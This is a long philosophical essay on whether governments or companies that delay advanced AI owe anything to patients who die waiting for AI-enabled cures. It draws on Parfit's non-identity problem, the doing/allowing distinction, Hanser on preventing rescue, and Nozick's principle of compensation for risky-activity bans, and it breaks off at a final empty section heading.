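Suppose governments agree in 2027 to delay advanced AI for ten years. Because of the delay, a programmer stays in her home city, marries a neighbour, and has a daughter in 2033. Otherwise she would have moved to another city for a job at a fast-growing AI company and had children with someone she met there. The daughter develops leukaemia at six and dies in 2040. AI would have led to a cure in 2032 without the delay, but the cure now arrives in 2042.

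Without the delay, there would have been a cure, but the girl's parents would not have had a child together, so she would never have existed. If her seven years were worth living, the delay did not leave her worse off than she would otherwise have been, even though it seems natural to say that it caused her death.

This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that if the same couple conceives at even a slightly different time, a different sperm will probably fertilise the egg and they will have a different child. Parfit asked how many people could say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. A worldwide restriction on AI would similarly change where people work, when they travel and when they go to bed. It might not affect conceptions in its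 first week, but after several years it would have changed most of them. More than a billion people will probably be born during a ten-year delay.

In Parfit's own example, a community uses up its natural resources. People live slightly better for two centuries, and then the quality of life falls greatly. The descendants who suffer would not have existed if the community had conserved its resources, so it has not made any of them worse off. Parfit still thought such a fall must give the community some reason to conserve, and concluded that the moral theory he was looking for could not be purely person-affecting.

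The problem affects both sides of the dispute about AI. If companies rush and leave a poorer or more dangerous world, most people born decades later would not have existed without the rush, so they cannot say that it left them worse off either.

It is especially awkward for compensation, which normally tries to put people in the position they would have been in without the wrong. Without the wrong, the girl with leukaemia would never have existed. Courts have met the same difficulty in "wrongful life" cases, where a disabled child sues over medical negligence, but the parents would have had a different child if the negligence hadn't happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most courts have felt forced to reject these claims.

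### Duties that might survive the problem

One response is that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anybody. On this view, if the same number of children will live either way, it is better that they be children who can recover from leukaemia. This gives a government an impersonal reason to avoid needless delay. The total view, which extends this reasoning to populations of different sizes, leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one in which everyone lives very well. Even a milder version does not identify anyone to compensate, because the children who would have fared better without the delay are different children from those born under it.

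A duty to whoever will exist faces the same obstacle. A health minister planning for 2039 should care about the sick children of 2039 without knowing who they will be, and in one sense a delay makes "the sick children of 2039" worse off. Parfit doubted that any familiar moral principle could use this description to explain why such a choice was wrong. The duty is still plausible as a standard for planning, because a minister who ignored it would be doing the job badly, even if no particular child could later claim the benefits lost to the delay.

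Some philosophers look instead for a right that a choice can violate without leaving anyone worse off. If an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, it wrongs him even if the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. Future people might similarly have a right to a decent minimum, which they can claim once they exist. Parfit objected that people who are glad to be alive would probably waive a right if respecting it would have meant they never existed.

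It is also doubtful that a delay would breach such a right. A child who grows up with the medicine of the late 2020s has better care than almost everyone in history, so only a very demanding minimum would put her below it. A child born into severe poverty does fall below any reasonable minimum, but her claim is to food, schooling and a doctor, which governments could provide without superintelligence.

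Another proposal is to redefine harm. Seana Shiffrin imagines someone dropping a gold bar from the sky as a gift and hitting the recipient on the head. The recipient has been harmed, even if the gold more than makes up for the injury. Elizabeth Harman argues that causing a person pain, disease or death is harm whether or not that person is worse off overall. The girl suffered all three, but the leukaemia caused them, and attributing them to the restriction would take a further argument.

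Pummer (2024) argues in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* that the suffering in a future life gives others a reason, from the viewpoint of the person living it, not to bring that life about. He holds that they have no corresponding duty to create happy lives. If the people born during a delay would suffer more than those who would have been born without it, that counts against the delay. But this reason does not show how much money a person whose life contains suffering should receive.

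David Boonin accepts the conclusion most of these philosophers are trying to avoid, that choices like depleting resources are not wrong if the resulting lives are worth living. He thinks they seem wrong because, in ordinary cases, people with bad lives have usually been made worse off by someone. His conclusion is hard to accept when a community knowingly ruins the world for its descendants, but easier to accept when a cure is delayed, since the people born during the delay would live about as well as people do now.

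### Which future people could have a claim

The non-identity problem does not apply to children already conceived when a restriction begins. Bostrom makes an exception for them in a footnote to the 2003 paper, because present choices can affect the lives of the people they may become. With about 130 million births a year, roughly 100 million children have been conceived but not yet born at any moment. If one of them dies at seven because a cure arrived late, that child loses as much from the delay as a child already born would, so these children will be able to make any claim that living patients can.

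Parents may have a claim of their own. The programmer was alive in 2027, and without the delay she would probably not have watched a child die. She can say the delay left her worse off, although she might not want to, since without it she would not have had this daughter.

Children conceived later have no such complaint about the original decision, but they may have one about decisions made after their conception. Suppose the governments review the agreement in 2034, when the girl is one. If they ended it then, the cure would arrive in 2039, in time to save her. She already exists, so extending the delay leaves her worse off than ending it. Any claim she has is against the people who extended the delay in 2034, and it covers only the last three years. A government that reviews its restriction every year will therefore face new possible claimants at each review. If it had instead bound itself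 irrevocably for ten years in 2027, it would face none among the children conceived after the restriction had changed who was born.

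## The surgeon who is stopped: whether delay harms anyone

A patient who is alive when a restriction begins can say that it left her worse off. It is harder to say whether the people who imposed it harmed her. Two readers argued about this when Bostrom posted his paper online in February 2026. One, who opposed pausing AI, wrote that people who keep a cancer cure from arriving in time have harmed the person who dies, whatever they call it. The other, who defended regulation, replied that people sue a factory whose carcinogens gave them cancer, but they don't sue a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure, or the agency that turned down a grant application.

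The opponent of a pause answered that if a gunman forces a surgeon to stop operating and the patient dies, the gunman has harmed the patient, and that a government harms patients in the same way when it forces AI companies to stop speeding up medicine. The defender of regulation agreed that the gunman harms the patient but denied that force makes the difference, since a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient. The defender added that forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not the people the scientist's discoveries would have helped.

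The defender later conceded that anyone who dies is harmed, but still held the disease responsible, not the regulators. On this view, people have no right to the results of a scientist's work unless public money has already paid for it. Most people would say that cancer killed the patient, and would think it wrong to take revenge on whoever had slowed the research. The defender cared about the word "harm" because people expect a stronger justification for a policy that harms than for one that fails to prevent harm. Calling delay a harm would give regulators more to justify before anyone had compared the lives at stake.

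Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, writes that delay imposes "massive, concrete harms on people alive today", but he thinks it can still be worthwhile. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because far more people would die waiting than the delay would save.

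The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went much further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), calling preventable deaths that result from slowing AI "a form of murder". But a murderer normally intends the victim's death. Legislators who slow AI to avoid a catastrophe may expect some patients to die waiting, but those deaths make no one safer, and the legislators would be glad if every patient recovered some other way. Calling them murderers also leaves out the people the restriction might save.

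### Worse off than without the restriction

The simplest account of harm, the counterfactual one, favours the opponent of a pause. On this account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. The woman with the fatal nerve disease would have lived longer without the restriction, so it counts as harming her.

This assumes that unrestricted AI would have gone well. If it would have killed everyone before her disease killed her, the restriction lengthened her life. Nobody will ever know which would have happened, so at most someone could estimate that the restriction lowered her chance of living longer.

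A more serious problem is that, on this account, too many things count as harms. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys a set of golf clubs to give to Robin, but then keeps them. Robin is worse off than if Batman had given him the clubs, but it seems wrong to say that Batman harmed him rather than just failed to benefit him.

Ordinary laws raise the same difficulty. Bostrom notes that taxes on data centres, and employment laws that make it harder to lay off workers, would probably slow AI even if governments passed them for other reasons. On the counterfactual account, a law that protects clerks from dismissal might harm cancer patients. Some people might loosely call this harm, but hardly anyone would conclude that the legislature owes those patients anything. Showing that people would have been better off without a delay is therefore not enough to establish Premise 3,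 that imposing a delay is the kind of act that creates duties to those who lose by it.

If we instead measured harm against people's present condition, we would clear the gunman along with the regulators. By that measure, a restriction takes nothing from a patient who has never had the cure. But the patient on the operating table hasn't had her cure either, and the gunman plainly harms her.

The two sides also disagree about which policy is the default. The defender of regulation complained that even talking about the "cost in lives" of a restriction treats unrestricted development as normal. Barnett thinks it is normal. He favours a "presumption of liberty", under which people may innovate unless someone gives a good reason to stop them, and he points out that caution across a whole society usually requires coercion. This is a reasonable principle for protecting developers, since they are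 the ones the government coerces. But the patient's complaint doesn't depend on coercion, because she would be just as badly off if someone had stopped the research by tricking the developers instead of threatening them.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Philosophers have tried to separate the gunman from the retiring scientist by distinguishing between doing harm and allowing it. On Philippa Foot's account, people do harm if they start the sequence of events that leads to it or keep that sequence going. They allow harm if they fail to stop a sequence already under way, or if they remove an obstacle that would have stopped it.

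Foot thought that people have a stricter duty to avoid doing harm than to prevent it. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a scarce drug. It can give the whole dose to one patient or save five others who each need a fifth of it. Most people think the hospital may save the five, but that it would be wrong to kill a healthy person to make a medicine that would save five.

On Foot's account, people who restrict AI allow deaths, because the diseases were already under way and the restriction only removes something that might have stopped them. This is a more careful version of the claim that cancer killed the patient, and it gives premise 3 little support. But the gunman also only removes something that would have stopped the disease, so Foot's account puts him in the same category as a passer-by who doesn't know how to operate, and few people would accept that.

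The distinction doesn't settle every case, even when it is clear who does what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two choices that Foot compared. One is whether to frame and kill an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill five people. The other is whether to turn a runaway trolley away from five people towards one. Each is a choice between killing one person and letting five die, but most people find turning the trolley much easier to accept.

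Even if an AI cure is only probable, blocking it is still different from failing to provide it. The uncertainty makes the patient's expected loss smaller, but it doesn't change which of the two someone has done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a poisoner who puts small doses in someone's meals can kill them even if they had a 20% chance of surviving, while someone can guarantee that a plant dies just by failing to water it.

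*Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (McMahan, 1993) considers how complete aid is when someone withdraws it. In one example, a worker seals a cracked pipe that is leaking poison into the water supply, then returns a year later and removes the seal. He has killed the people who die from drinking the water. In another, a boy holds back a flood by keeping his finger in a dike until he gets hungry and leaves. The town floods, but the boy has only let people die. The seal was already working and required nothing more from the worker, while the boy had to stay to keep the water back.

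A company that stops its own research is like the boy, because the research won't produce a cure unless the company keeps working. It would be more like the worker if it remotely deleted a model that a hospital was running on its own computers to keep patients alive. But McMahan considers only cases in which someone removes life-supporting aid or protection. A treatment that nobody has developed is not yet protecting anyone, and a government that restricts AI is usually stopping other people's work.

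### Preventing a rescue

In 1999, the philosopher Matthew Hanser argued that preventing a person from being saved is a way of doing harm, distinct from both killing and merely letting die. He imagines a car heading for a cliff, with a rock in its path that would stop it. Someone moves the rock, and the driver goes over the edge.

This description applies only if the rescue was really coming. If the car would have missed the rock, moving the rock prevented nothing. But if the rock would have saved the driver, it doesn't matter whether somebody else was about to move it. Here Hanser's account does better than the counterfactual one. Suppose the United States and China each ban the same AI project, and either ban alone would have stopped it. Removing just one ban would leave the patient no better off, so on the counterfactual account neither ban harms her. On Hanser's account, each government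 can be responsible for preventing her rescue, and neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other's ban.

He can also answer the claim that patients have no right to a scientist's labour. A woman with failing kidneys has no right to her cousin's kidney, but if the cousin wants to donate one and someone locks the cousin up to prevent it, that person wrongs them both. The woman has no positive right to the kidney, but she does have what philosophers call a negative right, a right that others not do something to her. Similarly, a patient waiting for AI medicine might have no claim against a company that decides not to develop it, but still have one against people who stop a willing company.

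So far this supports the opponent of a pause. But Hanser also thinks that preventing a rescue is, other things equal, no worse than letting someone die. Suppose the only way to bring medicine to five dying people is to move the rock. If he is right, moving it is like giving the scarce drug to the five patients, which most people allow, rather than like killing someone to make medicine. But he says that when someone disconnects a life-support machine, it matters greatly who does it, for what reason and by what authority, so an enemy who does it out of malice may be as bad as a killer. The gunman is probably like that enemy, but a legislator trying to avert a catastrophe isn't.

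If Hanser is right, each reader in the exchange was half right. Forcibly delaying a cure does harm the patients it would have saved, but regulators need no stronger justification for the delay than for letting the same number of people die. A government that restricts AI may prevent some people's rescue. If it doesn't restrict AI, and a company's system kills people, the government has let them die. Preventing a person's rescue and letting a person die would be equally serious, so the government could simply compare the number of lives lost in each case.

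The company's own choice is different, because launching a system that kills people is killing, while waiting as people die of disease is only letting them die. Anyone who thinks killing is worse should want the company to be more cautious than Bostrom's models imply, since they count a death from AI and a death from old age as equally bad. When a reader objected that this made a risky launch equivalent to deliberately killing some people so that the rest could live longer, Bostrom replied that holding a lottery to decide whom to kill might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes were the same. That reply is fair for a government that doesn't intervene, but a company that releases a fatal system does more than allow technology to progress.

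Some philosophers reject the moral distinction between killing and letting die. Rachels, in *Killing and Starving to Death*, argues that letting people die is just as bad as killing them, so people who don't give to famine relief are doing something far worse than they suppose. McMahan also doubts the distinction. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than an entire human life, when the choice is between killing one person to save two and letting the two die.

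On Rachels's view, it makes no moral difference whether a government blocks a cure or fails to fund one. This strongly supports Premise 3, but it also supports a similar claim against almost everyone. It implies that a legislature that delays AI has a duty to the patients who die waiting, and that a billionaire who buys a yacht instead of funding medical research does too. People dying of malnutrition now would have at least as good a claim on the billionaire's money, and they would be much easier to save. The argument therefore can't show that people who restrict AI have a special duty, because it gives nearly everyone a similar one.

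### Where each restriction belongs

Restrictions on AI differ in how closely they resemble the gunman's act. The mildest are like a talented student's decision to become a pianist instead of a surgeon. Patients die whom she would have saved, but none of them can complain about her choice. A government that doesn't fund medical AI is in a similar position, and so is a company that decides not to train a more capable model. Unless the government or company has promised the patients something, only someone like Rachels would say it has wronged them.

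A surgeon who walks out during an operation has less of an excuse. By McMahan's rule he lets the patient die, because the operation needed more work from him. But he had accepted the patient, who could have found another surgeon if he had refused, and his fault is abandoning someone who relied on him. A company could do something similar by withdrawing a model that doctors were using partway through a patient's treatment. Most self-restraint happens before anyone relies on the product. Bostrom expects that if a leading company uses up its lead to work on safety, the pause will end on its own when a competitor catches up. Such a pause is more like a surgeon postponing an operation while others in the town are still learning to perform it.

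It is harder to say whether companies that agree to pause are withholding help or preventing it. If every surgeon in the town agrees to stop operating, each is only declining to work, but the patient has nowhere else to go. Each surgeon also agrees partly to get the others to stop. If one of them would otherwise have operated, the others have helped to prevent the patient's rescue, though only by persuading someone who was free to refuse. If they had threatened to cut off that surgeon's supply of anaesthetic, they would be much more like the gunman. The same would be true of AI companies that forced a rival to join a pause by denying it computing power.

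Executive orders and statutes block other people's work, so on Hanser's account either can prevent a rescue. They may differ in authority, but the patient's loss is the same. It matters more whether the rule is a complete ban or lets companies proceed once they meet a safety standard. A safety standard is like an order that keeps an operating theatre closed until it passes an inspection. Bostrom thinks a standard might be better than a ban in theory, but that it could be difficult to specify sensible criteria precisely enough. If the criteria are so vague that no theatre can ever pass, patients are no better off than under a ban.

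A treaty would stop AI development in every country that joins, and a tightly enforced global ban would stop it everywhere. The difference between blocking help and failing to give it matters especially for people in other countries, because most people think a government owes much more help to its own citizens than to foreigners. The United States may have no duty to pay for a clinic in Lagos, but it would still be wrong to stop a ship bringing medicine there. A patient in Nigeria therefore has a very weak complaint against the United States if a restriction only fails to help her, but a complaint about as strong as an American patient's if it prevents her rescue.

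### When the operation endangers other people

None of these cases yet includes the reason for restricting AI. Suppose the surgeon's equipment has a one-in-ten chance of exploding and killing all 40 people on the ward, including the patient. A guard locks the theatre, and the patient dies of her illness. The operation would have caused four deaths on average, so the guard was right to stop it. There are two ways to explain why. He may have infringed her right not to have her rescue blocked, but for a good enough reason. Or the danger may mean that she had no such right in this case, so he didn't wrong her.

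This matters because people can owe something even when they have acted rightly. Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker did nothing wrong, but nearly everyone thinks he should pay for the furniture. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's terms, he infringed the owner's right without violating it, because he had sufficient justification. If the guard is like the hiker, he or the people he protected may owe something to the patient's family.

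But the furniture wasn't a danger to anyone, and the hiker used it up for his own benefit. The guard stops the surgeon from risking the lives of people who haven't agreed to it, and takes nothing that belongs to the patient. A closer comparison is a surgeon who plans to save the patient by taking a kidney from an unwilling person in the next bed. If the police stop him and she dies, they owe her family nothing, because she never had a claim to that kind of rescue. She has a right only that others not interfere with a rescue the surgeon is free to carry out, and he isn't free to carry out this one.

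An ambulance speeding to hospital, by contrast, endangers pedestrians only slightly, so the driver may still speed. A guard who stopped every ambulance to remove that danger would wrong the patients inside. The danger from AI could be like either case. Launching at a 10% risk of killing everyone would kill about 820 million people on average. If a year's delay would remove most of that risk, a company that launches anyway resembles the surgeon with the explosive equipment. If the risk is 0.1% and a year's delay would halve it, the delay saves about four million lives on average, while some 62 million people die during the year. If AI could have saved even a tenth of them, the delay would lose more lives than it saves, and the people who impose it resemble the guard.

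Many restrictions would fall somewhere in between, and nobody agrees on the size of the risk. This makes it harder to say that the patient has lost nothing. Suppose ten hospitals have the same equipment and guards lock all ten theatres. On average, only one set of equipment would have exploded. The other nine patients would have recovered without anyone else getting hurt, and they die because the theatres are locked. The guards still did the right thing, because operating in all ten hospitals would have killed 40 people on average, whereas ten die with the theatres locked. None of the nine could have insisted on an operation at that risk. But 390 other people are safer because the patients went without treatment, and it seems unfair for the patients to bear the whole loss.

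This is an argument about fairness, and like premise 3, it doesn't require anyone to have harmed the patients. The premise is only that imposing the loss creates duties to the people who suffer it, so someone who rejects Hanser's account could still accept the premise on grounds of fairness. The duty would then fall mainly on everyone who gains safety from the restriction, and the guards would owe no more than anybody else. Robert Nozick defended a similar principle for people disadvantaged by bans on risky activities. A critic could reply that societies often ban dangerous things without paying the people who would have benefited from them. That reply is good when the losses are small or when most people gain from some bans and lose from others, but it is less convincing when the loss is someone's life, because a patient who dies can't benefit from later bans.

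The danger also justifies only as much delay as it requires. If the hospital could clear the ward in an hour, but the guard keeps the theatre locked for a week and the patient dies on the sixth day, the guard has prevented a rescue that no longer endangered anyone else. A restriction on AI could likewise outlast its justification. Bostrom suggests that if the people who decide are always neither very old nor very sick, they may keep finding reasons to postpone the launch, because waiting is in their own interest each time. He also warns that a pause might exempt national security projects and push the work into the military. Patients would then lose the medicine while much of the danger remained, so safety could no longer fully justify their loss.

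The guard should also check whether there is a safe theatre next door. For AI, that would mean allowing narrower medical systems while restricting the more dangerous general ones. Barnett doubts that this would be enough. He points out that doctors could not have had MRI scanners in 1925 just by spending more on medical research, because the machines also depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He therefore expects general-purpose AI workers to help patients far more than specialised biology programs, and thinks that what makes the general systems useful also makes them risky. If he is right, allowing narrow medical AI would save only some of the people who lose by a restriction. A government that banned the narrow systems too, without any evidence that they were dangerous, would still wrong the patients they could have saved.

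## The epileptic driver: Nozick's argument that those who prohibit must compensate

Guards who lock ten dangerous operating theatres may be right to do so and still unfairly leave the patients inside to bear the whole loss. The best-known argument that the people who gain safety should pay for it is in chapter 4 of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick was a libertarian who thought a legitimate state could do little more than protect people's lives, liberty, property and contracts, so he is a surprising ally for anyone who wants governments to pay patients. His argument is about people who are forbidden to do something risky, and extending it to patients waiting for AI medicine takes several further steps.

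No published work seems to take all of those steps, but different writers cover different ones. Gan notes that when a lab pauses for a year, its customers wait a year longer for each improvement, which supports premise 1. Bostrom works out who loses most by waiting, Hanser explains how blocking a rescue can wrong the person who needed it, and Nozick adds the duty to compensate.

### The driver and the roulette player

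A driver with epilepsy might have a seizure at the wheel and kill someone, so other people may forbid him to drive. But he might also drive for a lifetime without hurting anybody. Nobody can tell in advance which drivers will be harmless, and Nozick asks why such a driver should "bear the full burden of our inability". In a society built around cars, not driving is a serious disadvantage. The people who wanted safer roads must therefore compensate him.

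Nozick's principle of compensation applies to actions that "only might harm others". Under it, people who forbid such actions for their own security must compensate anyone the ban disadvantages.

Nozick argues that people may have the right to forbid something only on condition that they pay compensation. This answers the possible objection that they either have the right, and owe nothing, or don't have it, and should stop. His argument bears on premise 5 because it means that a legitimate ban can still leave a debt.

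Nozick thinks the driver is owed less than full compensation, which he defines as whatever leaves a person no worse off than if the other person had not acted. If taxis cost $6,000 a year and running a car would have cost the driver $4,500, the people who prohibit him from driving owe him $1,500. If he would have borrowed his brother's car for free and can't afford taxis, they owe him more, because he saves nothing on petrol and insurance that he could put towards fares.

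Those who prohibit an epileptic from driving don't have to compensate him for the pleasure he took in it, at least on Handfield's reading in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*. Handfield imagines someone who loves hunting down people who have wronged her. Nozick's state forbids this and offers her its own protection instead. She would rather hunt, but Nozick's argument requires that the protection be enough to compensate her. Handfield concludes that Nozick must measure disadvantage by some common standard, whatever the loss means to the particular person.

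Nozick also restricts the principle to activities that almost everyone does and that play an important part in their lives. People may stop someone from playing Russian roulette on them without compensating him. A factory's neighbours may also forbid an efficient but very dangerous process without compensating the owner, because he can earn a living in other ways. Nozick might make an exception if the process were the owner's only possible livelihood, or if a person's only possible enjoyment were playing roulette on others with a gun of 100,000 chambers, though he admits the second case is an extravagant supposition.

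### Is building advanced AI like driving?

Almost everyone drives, but only a few companies train the most advanced AI models. A company barred from training its next model can still sell the ones it has and build narrower ones. Like the factory owner, it is owed nothing under Nozick's principle, even if its investors lose billions. Governments sometimes pay companies more than the principle requires, as Germany did when it closed its nuclear plants.

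The company would get nothing even if its project were only just dangerous enough to justify a ban. But the size of the danger affects how natural the comparison with roulette seems. Bostrom prefers to compare AI to surgery, but *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) rejects a similar comparison with a new drug, because the risks from AI are global. It recommends developing AI slowly enough to make existential risk negligible, for example below 0.001% per century. That is one chance in 100,000, the same as one shot from the gun in Nozick's example. The 20% risk that Bostrom often uses is slightly worse than one shot from a six-chamber revolver. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, notes that many risk-management frameworks would treat even a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

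A developer could reply that training a model is just a way of writing software, which millions of people do. Nozick saw that almost any activity counts as ordinary under some description, since Russian roulette is a way of "having fun" and the dangerous factory process is a way of "earning a living". He found no rule for choosing between descriptions. Asking what the person can still do after the ban helps, because the company can go on writing software but the driver can no longer get around as other people do.

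Some people restricted by AI rules would have a better claim to compensation. Suppose a government licenses five companies to train advanced models and refuses a sixth. The sixth is more like the driver, because others are allowed to do what it can't. But a company can usually make its work safer and apply again, while the driver can't choose not to have epilepsy. An ordinary user would have the strongest claim. If a blind programmer relies on an AI model to do her job and a new law takes it away, the people who wanted the law might owe her the cost of a human assistant, minus what she used to pay for the model.

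Paying every company that agrees to stop would also be unwise, because people would start dangerous projects to collect the money. Nozick thinks nobody owes anything to a person who plans something harmful only to sell a promise not to do it.

### The patient whom nobody forbade to act

Suppose the driver with epilepsy used to take an elderly neighbour to hospital for dialysis three times a week. When the others stop him from driving, she loses her lift. Nozick's principle entitles her to no compensation, since nobody has forbidden her to do anything. If the others pay the driver in taxi rides, she may be able to share them. But paying an AI company would make its shareholders richer without producing the medicine that patients are waiting for.

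Nozick also gives patients few claims of their own. He describes a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. In Nozick's view, the researcher hasn't worsened anyone's situation, because others can still get the chemicals. So if a patient has a claim when AI is delayed, it must rest on something like Hanser's right not to have one's rescue blocked.

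The meaning of "disadvantage" creates another problem. Nozick measures disadvantage against the normal situation, not against how well off the person would otherwise have been. The driver is at a disadvantage because other people can drive. A patient waiting for a cure that doesn't exist yet lacks something everyone lacks, so the delay may leave her worse off without putting her at a disadvantage in Nozick's sense. Her claim would be stronger if patients in another country already had the cure.

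This way of measuring disadvantage is reasonable for lost convenience or profit, but less so when the loss is somebody's life. Nozick's reason for compensating the driver is that people who make themselves safer by restricting others shouldn't leave those others to bear the loss. That reason applies equally to the neighbour, who may lose much more than the driver, so anyone who accepts it for the driver should be willing to extend it to her, and then to the patient.

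But the extension needs a limit. If the neighbour stops going to dialysis, the hospital café also loses a customer, but nobody thinks the other drivers owe the café anything. Slowing AI could similarly leave almost everyone with a slightly smaller pension. A reasonable limit would be to compensate only losses too serious for a person to bear alone, such as an early death or years of severe illness. Nozick doesn't draw this line, so a defender of the compensation claim would have to argue for it.

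Nobody could prove that AI would have cured a particular patient in time. Handfield's subject, no-fault motor insurance, suggests a way around this. Drivers give up the right to sue each other for negligence, and in return they are paid after an accident without having to show who was at fault. They usually get less than they would if they won in court, but they are almost certain to get something. A fund for people who lose by a delay could likewise pay a standard amount to everyone with certain diseases. Some would receive money for a cure that would never have come, and others would receive much less than they had lost. Handfield thinks Nozick's common standard of disadvantage allows this kind of averaging.

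The patient also has to receive the money while she can use it. Nozick suggests that if the law promised a payment to people's estates, they could sell their rights to it while still alive. If the payment were $500,000 and a patient had a 40% chance of dying because of the delay, an investor might pay her up to $200,000 now. Nozick concedes that this wouldn't fully compensate anyone who died, but he thinks people might find it reasonably satisfactory beforehand.

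### Who would pay

Nozick thinks people who forbid a risky activity to gain security for themselves should compensate those they restrict. He imagines private agencies that protect their customers from crime and stop outsiders from punishing those customers by unreliable methods. Only customers who bought protection against such punishment must help compensate the outsiders, so those with a cheaper policy that covers just theft and assault owe nothing.

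Regulators, like the guards, gain no more safety than anyone else, and few officials would sign an order to delay AI if they had to pay personally. Nozick lets the public cover the liability of people who act on its behalf. Advocates who campaign for a restriction don't forbid anything. If someone writes to the council about a dangerous driver and the council stops him from driving, the letter-writer should pay no more than anyone else who uses the safer roads. Charging her more would discourage warnings.

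That leaves everyone whom the restriction makes safer, who would most naturally pay through taxes. But some of them opposed the restriction. In 1974 Nozick denied that merely receiving a benefit obliges a person to help pay for it, so he would probably not have made Barnett pay for safety that Barnett never asked for. By 1989 he was much more willing to make people contribute. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren 2026) quotes him that year calling his earlier position "seriously inadequate" and accepting taxes for public programmes that some taxpayers don't support.

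The restriction makes the patient safer too. Suppose it lowers the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. The healthy 25-year-old with sixty years left gains 1.2 years of life on average, while the patient, with three years left, gains about 22 days. If people funded the compensation in proportion to the years they gained, he would pay twenty times as much as she would, and she would receive far more than she paid.

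Such a fund could never be large enough to make up for every death. Nozick says that if a community is too poor to compensate the people it restrains, its members must keep giving until they are about as badly off as those people. If patients were included, healthy people would have to give until they were about as badly off as someone who is dying. Nobody would accept that, so the payment must have some upper limit when lives are at stake.

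### Could pay and does pay

Nozick sees another advantage in compensation. People won't impose a ban if they value the extra security less than the losses they would have to compensate. He applies this to locking people up because they seem likely to commit crimes. To compensate them properly, the public might have to keep them in something like a fenced resort with hotels, and the expense would discourage it from detaining many people. A government that had to pay patients for every year of delay would similarly have a reason to end the delay once the danger had passed. But it might also refuse to begin a delay that would have prevented a catastrophe, because it would have to pay long before anyone could see the benefit.

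Economists often use a weaker test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, even if they never pay. One of Kaldor's examples was the repeal of Britain's tariffs on imported grain, which made food cheaper but cost landlords money. He thought economists could say that the gains were large enough to cover the landlords' losses, but that whether to pay the landlords was a political question.

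Suppose a safety restriction affects a town of 1,000 people. It makes 990 healthy residents safer, and each of them would pay up to $2,000 for this, or $1.98 million in total. It also delays a treatment for ten sick residents, each of whom would accept the delay for $150,000, or $1.5 million in total. The restriction passes the test, because the gains exceed the losses by $480,000.

| | 990 healthy residents | 10 sick residents |
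|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | each gains $2,000 | each loses $150,000 |
| Each healthy resident pays $1,600 | each gains $400 | each gains $8,400 |

The Kaldor-Hicks test gives the same result in both rows, although the difference would be enormous to the sick residents. Nozick favors the second row. Discussing pollution, he says that society should presumably allow a polluting activity if its benefits are greater than its costs, and that the people who benefit should then actually compensate those who suffer from it. For him, the test determines only whether to go ahead, and compensation is still owed if the activity passes.

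The result of the test also depends on whether the sick residents are asked what they would pay to prevent the delay or what they would accept as compensation for it. If they are poor and could pay only $5,000 each, their total loss could come to $50,000 instead of $1.5 million. But a person who knew that the delay would kill her might refuse any sum, and the restriction would then fail the test even if it saved far more people than it killed. The test is much easier to use before anyone knows who will fall ill, because people do accept money for small risks of death, as when they take dangerous jobs for higher wages. By the time governments slow AI, though, many people will already know that they are dying.

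### Objections to the principle

Some of Nozick's harshest critics were other libertarians, who thought he had conceded too much. Warren reviews their objections and agrees with most of them. Randy Barnett, a legal scholar (not the Barnett who argues against pausing AI), objected that paying for something justifies an exchange only if both sides agree to it. Someone who takes a thing without consent and pays for it later has compensated the owner for a wrong, but the taking is still wrong. On this view, a government that has no right to stop a developer can't acquire one by paying.

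The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* makes a similar criticism. Nozick begins his book with rights that protect people's choices. In chapter 4 those rights become much weaker, and others may often override a person's choice if they pay for the loss. Payment can make up for the loss, but it doesn't undo the wrong of using someone without their consent. By chapter 7 he has returned to the stronger rights.

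The economist Murray Rothbard thought the principle could justify any tyranny, since a government can always claim to fear what its citizens might do. Warren adds that Nozick allows people to ban an activity even when they don't know how risky it is, as is the case with advanced AI. Warren would allow force mainly against aggression. An armed robber breaking into a house has begun to attack someone, but known robbers meeting for pizza have not, even if the meeting makes a robbery more likely.

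By that standard, a company training an AI model isn't attacking anybody. But Warren admits in a footnote that his approach would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments, and training a superintelligence is arguably a dangerous science experiment. He makes an exception for imminent catastrophe, and would let someone kill a mad scientist to save the world. He doesn't mention compensating the scientist there, so someone who used the exception to justify restricting AI would need another reason to compensate anyone.

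Other critics asked how anyone could know the right amount. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff complained that Nozick could only use his intuition to decide how much to pay. There is no market price, because the person never agreed to sell. Warren points out that Nozick still seems to think the offer is enough even if the person refuses it. This may be acceptable when the council offers a driver taxi fares, but it is much harder to believe that a government settles what it owes a dying woman by offering her $150,000 when she says no amount would be enough.

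The objections about consent are strong against Nozick's claim that payment can help make a ban permissible, but Premise 4 requires less than that claim. Like Feinberg's hiker, the people whom a restriction protects could owe something even if the restriction was justified without payment. The objections about the amount are harder to avoid. They suggest that any payment for a lost life would be a form of help and could not restore what the patient would have had.

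### What developers might owe

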